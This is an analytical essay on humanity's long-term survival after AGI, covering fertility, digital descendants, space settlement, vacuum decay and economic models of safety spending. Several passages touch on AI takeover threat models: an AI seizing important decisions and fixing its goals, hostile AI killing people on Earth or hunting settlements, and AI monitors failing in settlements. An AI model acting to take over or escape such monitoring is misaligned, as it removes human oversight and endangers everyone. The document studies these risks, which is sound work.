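Artificial wombs could mean that the number of births no longer depends on how many people want to be pregnant. A stable population of a million people who live for 80 years needs only 12,500 births a year, which a rich civilisation could easily afford. Somebody would still have to want the children and either raise them or tell AI to raise them. A lasting institution could have the goal of keeping at least a million humans alive, though it would face a hard choice if people freely decided to have no more children.

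Low fertility alone therefore seems unlikely to cause extinction. It would have to persist for many centuries in every community, while nobody with the power to change it did so. It would be more dangerous if people had also lost control of their civilisation, because they might then be unable to respond.

### Digital and altered descendants

People might instead leave the human species by choice, for example by copying their minds into computers or changing their bodies until they were no longer recognisably human. If a tenth of each generation of biological humans did this and the rest only replaced themselves, the number of biological humans would fall as fast as it would at 1.8 children per woman. About a million would be left after 2,600 years. If those who stayed had larger families, some biological humans might always remain.

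The change might not stay voluntary, because the competition between digital minds that Assadi describes could keep reshaping them. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, they could lose consciousness if it didn't help them compete economically. The civilisation might look more productive than ever, though nobody in it felt anything. Because each change could be small and profitable, people might not notice when they had lost something they cared about.

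### Who counts as humanity

Whether humanity survives such changes depends on what "humanity" means. Torres compares several definitions. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI made on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. A narrower definition could include only *Homo sapiens*.

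How safe a future looks can depend on whether survival means that the civilisation lasts or that biological humans do. Suppose an AI civilisation has a 1 in 100 million chance of ending each year, and the biological humans within it have a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out each year. The civilisation then has a 99% chance of lasting a million years, but the humans have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

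Torres argues that Bostrom's definition has a strange consequence. If a superintelligence killed everyone on Earth and survived, "human extinction" would not have happened, because the superintelligence would itself count as humanity. The same could be true under Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the AI had enough moral status and counted as a descendant. So two people can agree that humanity must not go extinct even if one wants to save our species and the other hopes to replace it.

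Torres is right about the wording, but that doesn't commit Bostrom to regarding this outcome as acceptable. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Assadi quotes, also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so it would include a superintelligence that killed everyone and then did nothing of value.

People also disagree about why extinction would be bad. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process matters, so extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children. On further-loss views, extinction would also be bad because it would prevent things such as future happiness and scientific discovery. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held such a view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think the world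 would be better without humans, though most of them oppose killing anyone to achieve this. Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, and still thinks extinction caused by AI would be unimaginably terrible because of the suffering and death involved.

These moral views don't change the probability of any event, but the definition of humanity does change which events count as extinction.

| What happens | Only *Homo sapiens* counts | Descendants of comparable moral status also count | Any intelligence from Earth counts |
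|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, hostile AI or low fertility leaves no humans, but AI carries on | Extinction | Extinction, unless the AI counts as a descendant with comparable moral status | Survival |
| Everyone becomes digital | Extinction | Survival, if digital minds have comparable moral status | Survival |
| The digital minds later lose consciousness | Extinction has already happened | Probably extinction | Survival |
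| A software flaw destroys all digital minds after everyone has become digital | Extinction has already happened | Extinction | Extinction, unless other AI survives |

If only *Homo sapiens* counts as human, one of the main dangers is that people choose to change into something else, and this danger could grow as the technology improved. If digital descendants also count, the risk from disease and failed harvests falls sharply, because digital minds don't need food or catch biological diseases. But they would need electricity and working computers, and a single flaw or hostile program might destroy them all.

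Under the broader definitions, a mixture of biological and digital people would be safer than either alone. Few disasters would destroy both, although a hostile AI might.

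## Settlements beyond Earth

Spreading people over several worlds could protect humanity much as a mixture of biological and digital people could, because few disasters would reach every world at once. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation has to settle other planets. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that humanity has no other viable way to last, and Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting to settle Mars.

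Settlements protect against a disaster only if it can't spread between them, and some of the worst disasters could spread. Each new settlement would also be another place where somebody could start such a disaster.

### How settlements insure one another

Suppose each settlement has a yearly chance *d* of dying out and a yearly chance *b* of founding another. Let *q* be the chance that a settlement and all its descendants eventually die out. The first thing to happen to the settlement is either its own end, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or the founding of a second one, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). In the second case there are two lines of settlements, and both have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

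*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *b*/(*b* + *d*) × *q*²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. The second is the right one if *b* is greater than *d*, and otherwise every line dies out sooner or later. If humanity starts with *k* settlements, all of them and their descendants eventually die out with probability

(*d*/*b*)^*k*

Suppose that *d* is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 1 in 1,000. A single settlement's line then has a 1 in 10 chance of dying out, and the lines of three settlements have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all dying out. Each settlement lasts only 10,000 years on average, but humanity, starting with three, has a 99.9% chance of lasting forever. If early settlements lasted only 500 years on average, they would die out faster than they could found new ones, and all of them would eventually disappear.

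The formula assumes that humanity never runs out of places to settle. If there were room for only ten settlements, extinction would eventually be certain, but it would take more than a trillion years on average, provided that the survivors kept resettling the empty places at the same rate.

The other assumption, that settlements fail independently, matters far more. If one event with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 could destroy every settlement at once, humanity's chance of surviving a million years would fall to about 0.005%, however many settlements there were. For a 99% chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk of such an event would have to be below 1 in 100 million, the same limit as for a civilisation on one planet.

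In *The Precipice*, Ord judges that disease, war, tyranny and bad values are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another. He thinks hostile AI and vacuum decay would probably affect every settled planet. He therefore doesn't expect space settlement alone to eliminate existential risk.

### Which dangers would stop at one planet

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that space settlements would soon make humanity safe. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts that they would greatly reduce natural risk, since asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But on Ord's figures, natural threats are a tiny part of this century's risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI could take control of the whole Earth but fail to defeat a few people on Mars, or that terrorists who had used a disease to kill everyone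 on Earth could not spread it to other planets.

The point about natural risk is right for this century, but it is much weaker if AGI removes most other dangers. By Ord's estimate, natural threats alone would leave humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. A few independent settlements could remove nearly all of that risk.

Thorstad's argument is also stronger for AI than for disease. A flight to Mars takes more than half a year with present rockets, so most infections would become obvious before the passengers landed, and the settlers could turn the ship away. They would be less safe from a disease that stayed hidden for years, or from one that an enemy sent deliberately.

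In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replied that some settlements might escape even hostile AI. A harmful program or idea can travel at the speed of light, but it has no effect unless somebody receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and some might leave to protect humanity from extinction. They could refuse all contact, perhaps using their own superintelligence to enforce the rule. Rendall admits that such controls would sometimes fail, but humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of settlements survived.

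A commenter objected that an AI wanting everyone dead would not need anyone to receive its messages. Sending an automated killer probe is far easier than sending a colony, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits so far away. The commenter thought an AI's reasons for killing isolated people on Earth, such as a need for all available resources, might also apply to people on Pluto.

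Isolated settlements would offer more protection from a hostile AI if their chances of escaping it were independent. Suppose there were ten settlements, each with a 10% chance of escape. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would escape would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If an AI that could find one could find them all, the probability would be only 10%. The second case seems closer to the truth within the solar system, because the same AI could reach every settlement within a few years.

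### How much AGI would shorten the wait

Settlements around other stars would be a better refuge. Ćirković notes that if nothing can travel faster than light, people many light years apart might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another system. Thorstad replies that humanity will not spread across many star systems for many millennia, which is too late to support the hope that the present danger will be short.

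His paper deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. AI could also greatly shorten the wait for starships. The spacecraft now leaving the solar system would need roughly 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star, while a ship moving at half the speed of light would need less than nine. Most of the delay is therefore the time needed to invent and build fast ships, which AGI could reduce.

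Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2013 paper that humanity could launch probes towards every galaxy it can ever reach, using about six hours of the Sun's total energy output. Self-copying machines would first take Mercury apart and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. AGI might provide machines that can mine, manufacture and make their own repairs without human help. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a 2025 EA Forum post by Jordan Stone, refers readers to the paper as the seminal work on rapid expansion.

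If they are right, the delay before the first launch could be decades instead of millennia. But crossing the galaxy would still take about 200,000 years at half the speed of light, and AGI could not shorten that much further. The probes would carry machines instead of passengers, so they would create human settlements only if the machines could raise children on arrival or if digital people counted as human.

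When Stone wrote, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first interstellar mission with people aboard was 2248. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2116 and a 25% chance that it would happen after 2500. Settlers would also need to become independent of Earth before they could serve as a backup, because a town on Mars that relied on Earth for spare parts would die out soon after the people on Earth did.

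How much warning a settlement has of danger from another star also depends on how fast the danger travels. If a fleet left a star ten light years away at half the speed of light, light from the launch would arrive ten years before the fleet. If the fleet travelled at 99% of the speed of light, the light would arrive only about five weeks before it.

### War between settlements

Settling space might create more danger than it removes. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues this in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, and Torres argued in 2018 that colonising the galaxy would make humanity less secure because the distances would rule out any common government able to keep the peace.

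Deudney expects weapons to be so destructive that distance will give little protection. He predicts, in a passage Rendall quotes, that the solar system will resemble "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He adds that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, though not across the outer solar system or beyond.

Rendall thinks that distance would make war between settlements both difficult and pointless. A weapon that could destroy a settlement is no threat if nobody can deliver it, and a slow delivery would give the settlers time to prepare. Distant settlements would also have less to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, he suggests, because they have so little to do with each other. One theory is that South American states have fought so few wars because barriers such as the Amazon keep them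 apart.

This reasoning is more convincing for wars of conquest than for wars of extermination. A government that feared a future attack might strike first even if it wanted nothing its neighbour had. Still, having many settlements would insure against extinction if wars destroyed only some of them. If war made each settlement in the earlier example five times as likely to die out in a given year, *d*/*b* would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Three settlements would then have a 12.5% chance of all dying out eventually, but ten would have only a 0.1% chance. War would be a much greater threat if its weapons could spread from one settlement to all the others.

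### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

Stone lists several dangers that might destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy. Somebody might build armed machines that travel between stars, copy themselves and attack any civilisation they find. Somebody might also make strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that could convert ordinary matter on contact, or deliberately trigger vacuum decay. When he wrote the post, Stone was certain that self-copying machines were possible and gave a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilisation. He gave a 20% chance that the danger from strange matter was real, and an 80% chance that it would be fatal if so. He suspects that his list covers less than half of all such dangers.

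He argues that a large civilisation would almost certainly suffer one of these disasters eventually, because any of its many star systems could start one. In a comment on the post, Ord gave a simple model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself (about 1 in 950 a year) and a 1 in 1 million chance per century of destroying every planet (1 in 100 million a year). People resettle any planet that is destroyed, unless all of them are destroyed in the same century.

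| Settled planets | Yearly risk of losing them all | Chance of surviving 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 950 | nil |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | nil |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% |
| 6 | 1 in 14 million | 93% |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | nil |

The risk falls steeply at first because the planets act as backups for one another. After the sixth planet, the risk rises again because each additional planet adds more danger to the others than it removes. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A handful of settlements would give humanity nearly all the available protection, and they might all fit around one star if they were independent enough.

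Ord calculated that if the galaxy had 100 billion settled systems, each would have to keep its chance of destroying everyone to about 1 in 10 trillion per century to hold the total risk to 1% per century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. Even at that level of risk, there would be practically no chance of surviving a million years.

A larger population within one system need not add risk in the same way. Ord reasons that a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen, but there may be nobody who can restrain the most reckless system. He suggests that most settlements could pose no threat. Some could contain only machines that gather energy. Others could have people living with simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside.

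Another commenter, Michael St Jules, thought that Stone had treated the risks as too independent. If a disaster is physically impossible, it will never happen, however many settlements there are or years pass. Nobody yet knows which disasters are possible, but the chance that one ever happens cannot be higher than the chance that it is possible, so a disaster with a 10% chance of being possible cannot have a 99% chance of destroying the galaxy.

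### Whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay

Vacuum decay would be the worst case, because nobody could stop it. It happens very rarely in nature, if at all, but advanced technology might be able to start it.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that empty space could decay. Assuming it could, they then estimated how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause the decay. Eleven said 0%, and five gave answers between 90% and 100%.

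The paper reports an average of 18.8% for the second question, but this seems to be a mistake. Five answers of at least 90%, plus the two others it describes (10% and 50%), would make the average at least 25%. Multiplying the averages for the two questions gives a chance of about 9% that technology could trigger vacuum decay, or at least 12% if the corrected average is used. Neither figure deserves much weight, because few physicists replied and their answers varied widely. Stone and colleagues also suspect that some gave low answers because they feared the press would use the survey to attack existing particle accelerators.

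Those who said 0% often argued that the universe would already have decayed if anything could trigger decay, because it began extremely hot and natural events have since reproduced every experiment people could think of. Those at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Stone's post, gave a counterexample to the second argument. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

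*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, explains why the relevant experiment may never have happened in nature. A bubble has to exceed a certain size before it can grow, like a gas bubble in a fizzy drink. The energy needed may be less than a quarter of a food calorie. But somebody would have to pack an enormous number of Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field that gives other particles mass, into a tiny space in exactly the right state. Cosmic rays show that collisions between two particles are safe at energies far above those of present accelerators, but they provide almost no evidence about collisions that bring many particles together in a precise arrangement.

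Making such an arrangement looks almost impossible. Producing even one of the required Higgs bosons could take an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon, and nobody knows how to put the bosons into the right state. Tiny black holes might also trigger the decay, though physicists disagree about whether they would. With existing techniques, making one might take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

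The essay puts the chance that a galactic civilisation could trigger vacuum decay at about 25%. More than half of that comes from unknown physics, and this part of the estimate is an acknowledged guess. Even if the figure is right, a civilisation confined to one solar system would be very unlikely to trigger vacuum decay. The danger would grow mainly with the resources any one group controlled, so a limit on those resources might be easier to enforce than a ban on every dangerous experiment.

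### Attack and defence between the stars

For dangers other than vacuum decay, much depends on whether attack beats defence over interstellar distances. In his 2025 post, Stone argued that it would, noting that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took centuries to build. He could not imagine a defence against a self-copying probe that studied its target and redesigned itself to match. He has since changed his mind and now expects physics to favour defence, although he is unsure by how much.

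Finnveden had already argued, in reply to the post, that defence was more likely to win. An attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small area to destroy something far away, and the defender can move unpredictably. Suppose an attacker ten light years away aims a laser at a space station. He sees where the station was ten years ago, and his beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the station has changed its speed by one metre per second during those twenty years, it could be more than 600,000 kilometres from where he expected it. A planet cannot dodge like this, so people in movable stations would be much safer from such weapons than people on planets.

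Probes could correct their course in flight, but they would have to slow down or strike at enormous speed, and they would begin with few resources. Finnveden expects an advanced civilisation to notice self-copying machines and destroy them before they became too numerous. Stone now agrees that such machines might be easy to defend against, unless somebody released them in uninhabited space. There they might multiply for centuries before anyone saw them. A hostile AI hiding in the asteroid belt would pose the same problem on a much smaller scale.

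In 2025 Stone wanted to ban interstellar travel until people had solved these problems. He thought the solution would have to be a government that knew every route to a galactic disaster, could observe all relevant activity and could stop it. He admitted that this sounded authoritarian and came close to describing God. A common constitution for all settlements, which Ord has long favoured, would be a milder version.

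Buck Shlegeris and Finnveden suggest sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce a few rules. This would avoid the delay of asking Earth for instructions, but the monitors would have to keep their goals for as long as the settlement lasted. If every settlement used the same monitor, they would all share any flaw it had. Using different monitors would make it more likely that at least one failed, and one failure would be enough for disaster if the danger was vacuum decay.

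Finnveden is optimistic partly because interstellar travel is difficult. If very capable AI is aligned, he expects it to have plenty of time to find good solutions first. Stone worries that people might act too hastily. If AI sped up the building of starships more than it improved human judgement, the first settlers could leave before anyone had agreed on the rules. Faster ships might overtake early, slow ones, but not probes that had left at nearly the speed of light.

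### Hostile aliens

Human restraint would not prevent a disaster caused by aliens, such as a bubble of vacuum decay, which could already be on its way. Stone argues that if other advanced civilisations exist, one of them will probably cause a disaster that reaches humanity, whether or not it intends harm.

A commenter, Joseph Chu, replies that aliens have had plenty of time to do this. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and the Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, so others could have appeared up to 9 billion years ago. If a civilisation needs about 100 million years to settle a galaxy, one should have reached the Earth by now, or destroyed it. Chu concludes that either humanity is alone in the galaxy, the dangers are exaggerated, or any aliens nearby are benign. Stone answers that people could only find themselves in a place that aliens had not destroyed.

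Published estimates suggest that any aliens are very far away. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord calculated in 2018 a 53% to 99.6% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 39% to 85% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues assumed that rapidly expanding civilisations exist and that their spread explains why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. They estimated in 2021 that humanity's descendants might meet such a civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

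Both results depend on uncertain assumptions about how easily life and intelligence arise. If humanity were equally likely to meet aliens at any time in the next 200 million years, the yearly chance would be 1 in 200 million, and the chance within a million years would be 0.5%. Not every meeting would end in extinction, so on these estimates hostile aliens would hardly affect humanity's chance of lasting a million years, though they could matter a great deal over a billion.

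Vacuum decay started by aliens could arrive before the aliens do. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of about one sterilising catastrophe in a billion years should apply to a bubble of vacuum decay whatever caused it. But they assumed a constant rate. If technological civilisations are becoming more common as the universe ages, the future rate could be higher than the past rate.

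## Whether richer societies would spend enough on safety

The detectors, inspections, food stores and settlements that could keep the yearly risk low would cost money. Humanity can already afford some protection, such as stockpiles of respirators, but has mostly not bought it. Some economists expect people to spend more on safety as they get richer, even if they care little about the distant future. If these economists are right, the wealth that AGI could bring would be a reason to expect the risk to fall.

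### Why the risk might rise and then fall

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, put this idea into a mathematical model. An economy divides its workers and scientists between two sectors. One produces ordinary consumption, *C*, and the other produces safety, *H*, which covers anything that makes a catastrophe less likely. The yearly risk is

*h* = *k* × *C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*

where *k* is a constant, *ε* is how strongly consumption raises the risk, and *β* is how strongly safety lowers it. If both sectors double in size, the risk changes by a factor of 2^(*ε* − *β*). When *ε* is smaller than *β*, growth lowers the risk even if the division of labour stays the same. When *ε* is larger, the safety sector has to grow faster than consumption just to keep the risk from rising.

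A growing economy has two reasons to shift workers towards safety. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and richer people have more to lose by dying. Economists often write the value of a year of life as

*u* = (*C*^(1 − *γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*)

where *C* = 1 is the consumption at which life is no better than death, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1.5, a year of life can never be worth more than 2, however rich people become.

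| Consumption | Value of a year of life | Value of the last 1% of consumption, as a share of the year's value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.17% |
| 64 | 1.75 | 0.07% |

People in the first row would give up 1% of their consumption to remove a risk of dying that year only if the risk was at least 0.5%. People in the last row would give up the same share to remove a risk one-seventh as large.

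A poor society accepts new dangers for the sake of growth, and its risk rises. Once it is richer, it spends heavily on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this upside-down U a Kuznets curve, and have looked for the same shape in pollution. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be near the top of the curve, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety. He also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

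Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. The health figures are weak evidence about spending to prevent extinction, because people who buy medical care get most of the benefit themselves.

### What the later version changed

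Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology, *A*, raises the risk directly. Society chooses what share *x* of its possible consumption to keep. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending money or by banning risky kinds of production. The yearly risk is now

*h* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

They assume that *β* is greater than *α*, which means a society could lower its risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. If *β* were not greater, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption shrink towards zero.

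Even with the best policy, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if *γ* is greater than 1. If *γ* is exactly 1, the yearly risk falls as *a*/*t*, which is too slow for the sum over all years to stay finite. If *γ* is below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies to support a value above 1.

In an illustration of the model with *γ* = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, the yearly risk of man-made catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000 today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe in this illustration. In the long run, people devote 60% of growth to safety, so their consumption rises by 0.8% a year while the yearly risk falls by 0.4% a year.

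Faster growth would greatly improve the chance of survival in this model. If AGI raised growth to 30% a year from today, the model would give a survival chance of about 97%, mainly because humanity would spend only a fifteenth as long at each dangerous level of technology.

However, the risk keeps falling only while technology keeps improving. In the illustration, technology has to advance 32-fold to halve the risk. If growth stopped at technological maturity, with the economy a million times as productive as it is now, the yearly risk would stay at about 1 in 10,000, and humanity would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Other parameters would give a different floor, but the risk would still have a floor as long as safety has steadily diminishing returns. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the risk would fall than to the claim that it would fall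 far enough for humanity to survive long-term.

The benefit of faster growth also depends on where the danger comes from. In an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones, each new technology carries a risk of extinction, so faster growth affects the total risk only if it changes how much technology people eventually develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster growth could raise or lower the risk once safety policy responds. Some safety measures, such as testing sewage for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once, while others, such as safety equipment, are needed in every laboratory.

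The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may well be high. But it adds, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth makes the transition riskier if danger increases more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. That could easily be true if AI did a century of science in ten years and people had no time to learn from the early accidents. The results also don't count against restricting a particular dangerous technology, because they concern growth across the whole economy.

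### How much risk people would accept for growth

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) treats advanced AI as a gamble that might bring much faster growth or might kill everyone. How much risk is worth taking depends mainly on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, enormous wealth can justify a large risk, but if it loses value quickly, survival matters far more.

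Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, made a similar comparison. They calculated the largest one-off chance of extinction that a planner acting for everyone would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, their answers were:

| *γ* | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
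| 2 | 0.001% |

The last two figures are so low partly because of an extreme assumption about how good life already is. The table's numbers fit the formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life is no better than death. If *γ* is 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about five times for the United States in 2019 and use about four times in their own illustration.

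If a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, the acceptable risk for *γ* = 1.5 is about 21%. A society a hundred times richer would accept only about 2% for the same increase in growth. This supports the idea that wealth makes people more careful, but it also suggests that people today might take a very large gamble to become that wealthy. Growiec and Prettner add that a few politicians and company directors may make the decision, and that they may be unusually willing to take risks.

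### Growth with no spending on safety

Growiec and Prettner also consider what happens if nobody responds to a growing danger. In this scenario, AI takes over the important decisions and fixes its goals before anyone realises that growth is making extinction more likely. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's model without the safety sector. They let the yearly risk rise with the logarithm of consumption, which is a fairly cautious choice because it means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of risk:

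*h* = *ε* × log *C*

If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate *g*, its logarithm after *t* years is *gt*, so the yearly risk is *εgt*. Adding up the risk over time gives

S(*t*) = exp(−*εgt*²/2)

The total grows without limit, so extinction is certain. The average time until it happens is the area under this curve, which is √(π/(2*εg*)).

If *ε* is 0.001 and growth is 3% a year, humanity lasts about 229 years on average and has about a 1 in 3 million chance of lasting a thousand years. Growiec and Prettner think growth might be about 20% to 30% a year after such a takeover, which would shorten the average to between 72 and 89 years. Faster growth shortens survival here because nobody spends the extra wealth on safety. The value of *ε* is only an illustration. If it were one in a million, humanity would last about 7,200 years on average at 3% growth.

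Three of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios avoid extinction from AI. In the first, transformative AI never arrives. In the second, it arrives but doesn't take over the important decisions, and people miss most of the extra growth. In the third, AI takes over but is both aligned and corrigible, which here means that it can correct its goals as people learn more. Growiec and Prettner assume that such an AI would notice the growing danger and spend enough to reduce it, and they set the risk from that AI to zero. The scenario is therefore not independent evidence that aligned AI would make humanity safe.

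### Who would pay

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for a time of perils, but doubts that it works. He objects that the risks from engineered diseases and hostile AI come from advancing technology, whereas in Aschenbrenner's original model risk comes from consumption. He also points out that assigning more workers to safety can't always reduce risk without new technology, and that this technology may itself be dangerous, as asteroid deflection could be.

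The later version addresses the first point by making technology the source of the risk. It only partly addresses the second, because in the model giving up consumption always increases safety, which leaves out dangers that no amount of spending can defend against.

Thorstad's more serious objection is that both versions assume somebody chooses the best policy for everyone. Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. A country with 5% of the world's people gets about 5% of the benefit, so it would not pay $1 billion by itself for a programme worth $10 billion to the world.

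The effect on survival could be very large. Suppose twenty equal countries each control a twentieth of the risk, and each counts only the benefit to its own people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, with the values from their illustration, then give roughly these chances of never suffering a man-made catastrophe:

| | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One planner acts for everyone | 65% | 97% |
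| Twenty countries act for themselves | 2% | 80% |

The twenty countries still become safer eventually, but at 2% growth they start about a century later, by which time the yearly risk has risen above 1%. Much faster growth would save them in most cases, provided the danger comes from having the technologies rather than from inventing them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy, but argue that it doesn't require unusual concern for the future, because even a fairly impatient planner would eventually pay for safety. They argue that slower growth would be safer only if policy failed badly and for a long time. But they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing such catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on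 reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. This estimate leaves out the cost of regulations and of work done mainly to prevent smaller disasters.

They also give an example in which faster growth is fatal because safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. If technology advances slowly enough, the total risk is finite, but if it advances faster than a certain rate, catastrophe becomes certain. AGI could create this situation if it accelerated research while laws and treaties still moved at the speed of human politics.

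Rivalry could keep the risk high even in a very rich world. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, a commenter argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that they would still fear it however much they consumed. Companies face a similar pressure. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the danger from AGI depends partly on market structure and institutions, because these affect how developers trade safety against speed. Wealth alone would not remove either kind of rivalry, so the economic argument still depends on something like an enforceable treaty.

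### Cheap safety and cheap danger

AGI would make nearly all work cheaper, including work on safety. A country might then pay for a whole safety programme by itself. If the benefit to the world was more than twenty times the cost, a country that received 5% of the benefit would gain by funding the programme alone. Countries could become able to afford stockpiles and disease detection this way. Cheaper safety work would help less with dangers that can be avoided only if everyone shows restraint, because one country's spending can't ensure that laboratories in another country are careful.

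AI would make dangerous work easier too. Suppose it made both sectors in Aschenbrenner's original model 1,000 times as productive, and people divided their effort between them as before. The yearly risk would fall about 32-fold if *ε* were 0.5 and *β* were 1, but rise by the same factor if the two values were swapped. Nobody knows the true values, and they probably differ between, say, disease and war. A society could respond by moving more AI labour into safety, but it would first have to know which work was dangerous.

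It would also have to know how much protection the extra labour provided. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem for a company that is still developing advanced AI and divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. In the main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rules allow, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take at least 17 months even if all the company's computing power went to safety research, and the company has 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

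The scenario's numbers come from other forecasters' judgements, not from measurements. More generally, Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. This would still be uncertain after the first AGI. Millions of AI researchers might make humanity much safer, or produce a lot of work that hardly changes the risk.

### Whether humanity would grow wiser

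Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser as well as richer. Sagan thought the danger arose because people "have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and self-discipline. He thinks a civilisation could develop these virtues even if its members did not, just as a well-run institution can be more patient than the people who work there.

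Thorstad finds this argument too vague to support a large fall in risk. It gives no reason to expect humanity to become much wiser, and doesn't show how much safer that would make it. For example, he argues that if a country with 5% of the world's people joined a united world, preventing extinction would become at most about twenty times as important to whoever was in charge. He thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than this could achieve. That is probably right for survival over a million years, but the model with twenty countries suggests that unity could still determine whether humanity survives the most dangerous period.

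He is also sceptical that governments could be much more patient. Some have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and citizens' assemblies can give more weight to the long term. But voters might reject a government much more patient than they are, since protecting people who will live thousands of years from now could require large sacrifices from people alive today.

AI advice could help richer societies spend enough on safety. A government might ignore a danger because nobody in it understands the science, or because the warning is buried in a long report. A truthful AI could explain the danger, estimate the cost of removing it and keep raising the matter after an election. It could also help rival governments find an agreement that benefits each of them, and help verify it.

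Better information would not by itself change what people want. Each of the twenty countries could understand the risk perfectly and still spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to foreigners. An honest adviser would have to tell each country that it was better off letting others pay. An AI that reliably did what impatient voters wanted would help them carry out impatient policies more efficiently. Its designers could make it argue for prudence, but they would then be choosing values for its users, who might prefer a competitor's AI that didn't do this.

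## Estimates of the risk after AGI, and what follows from them

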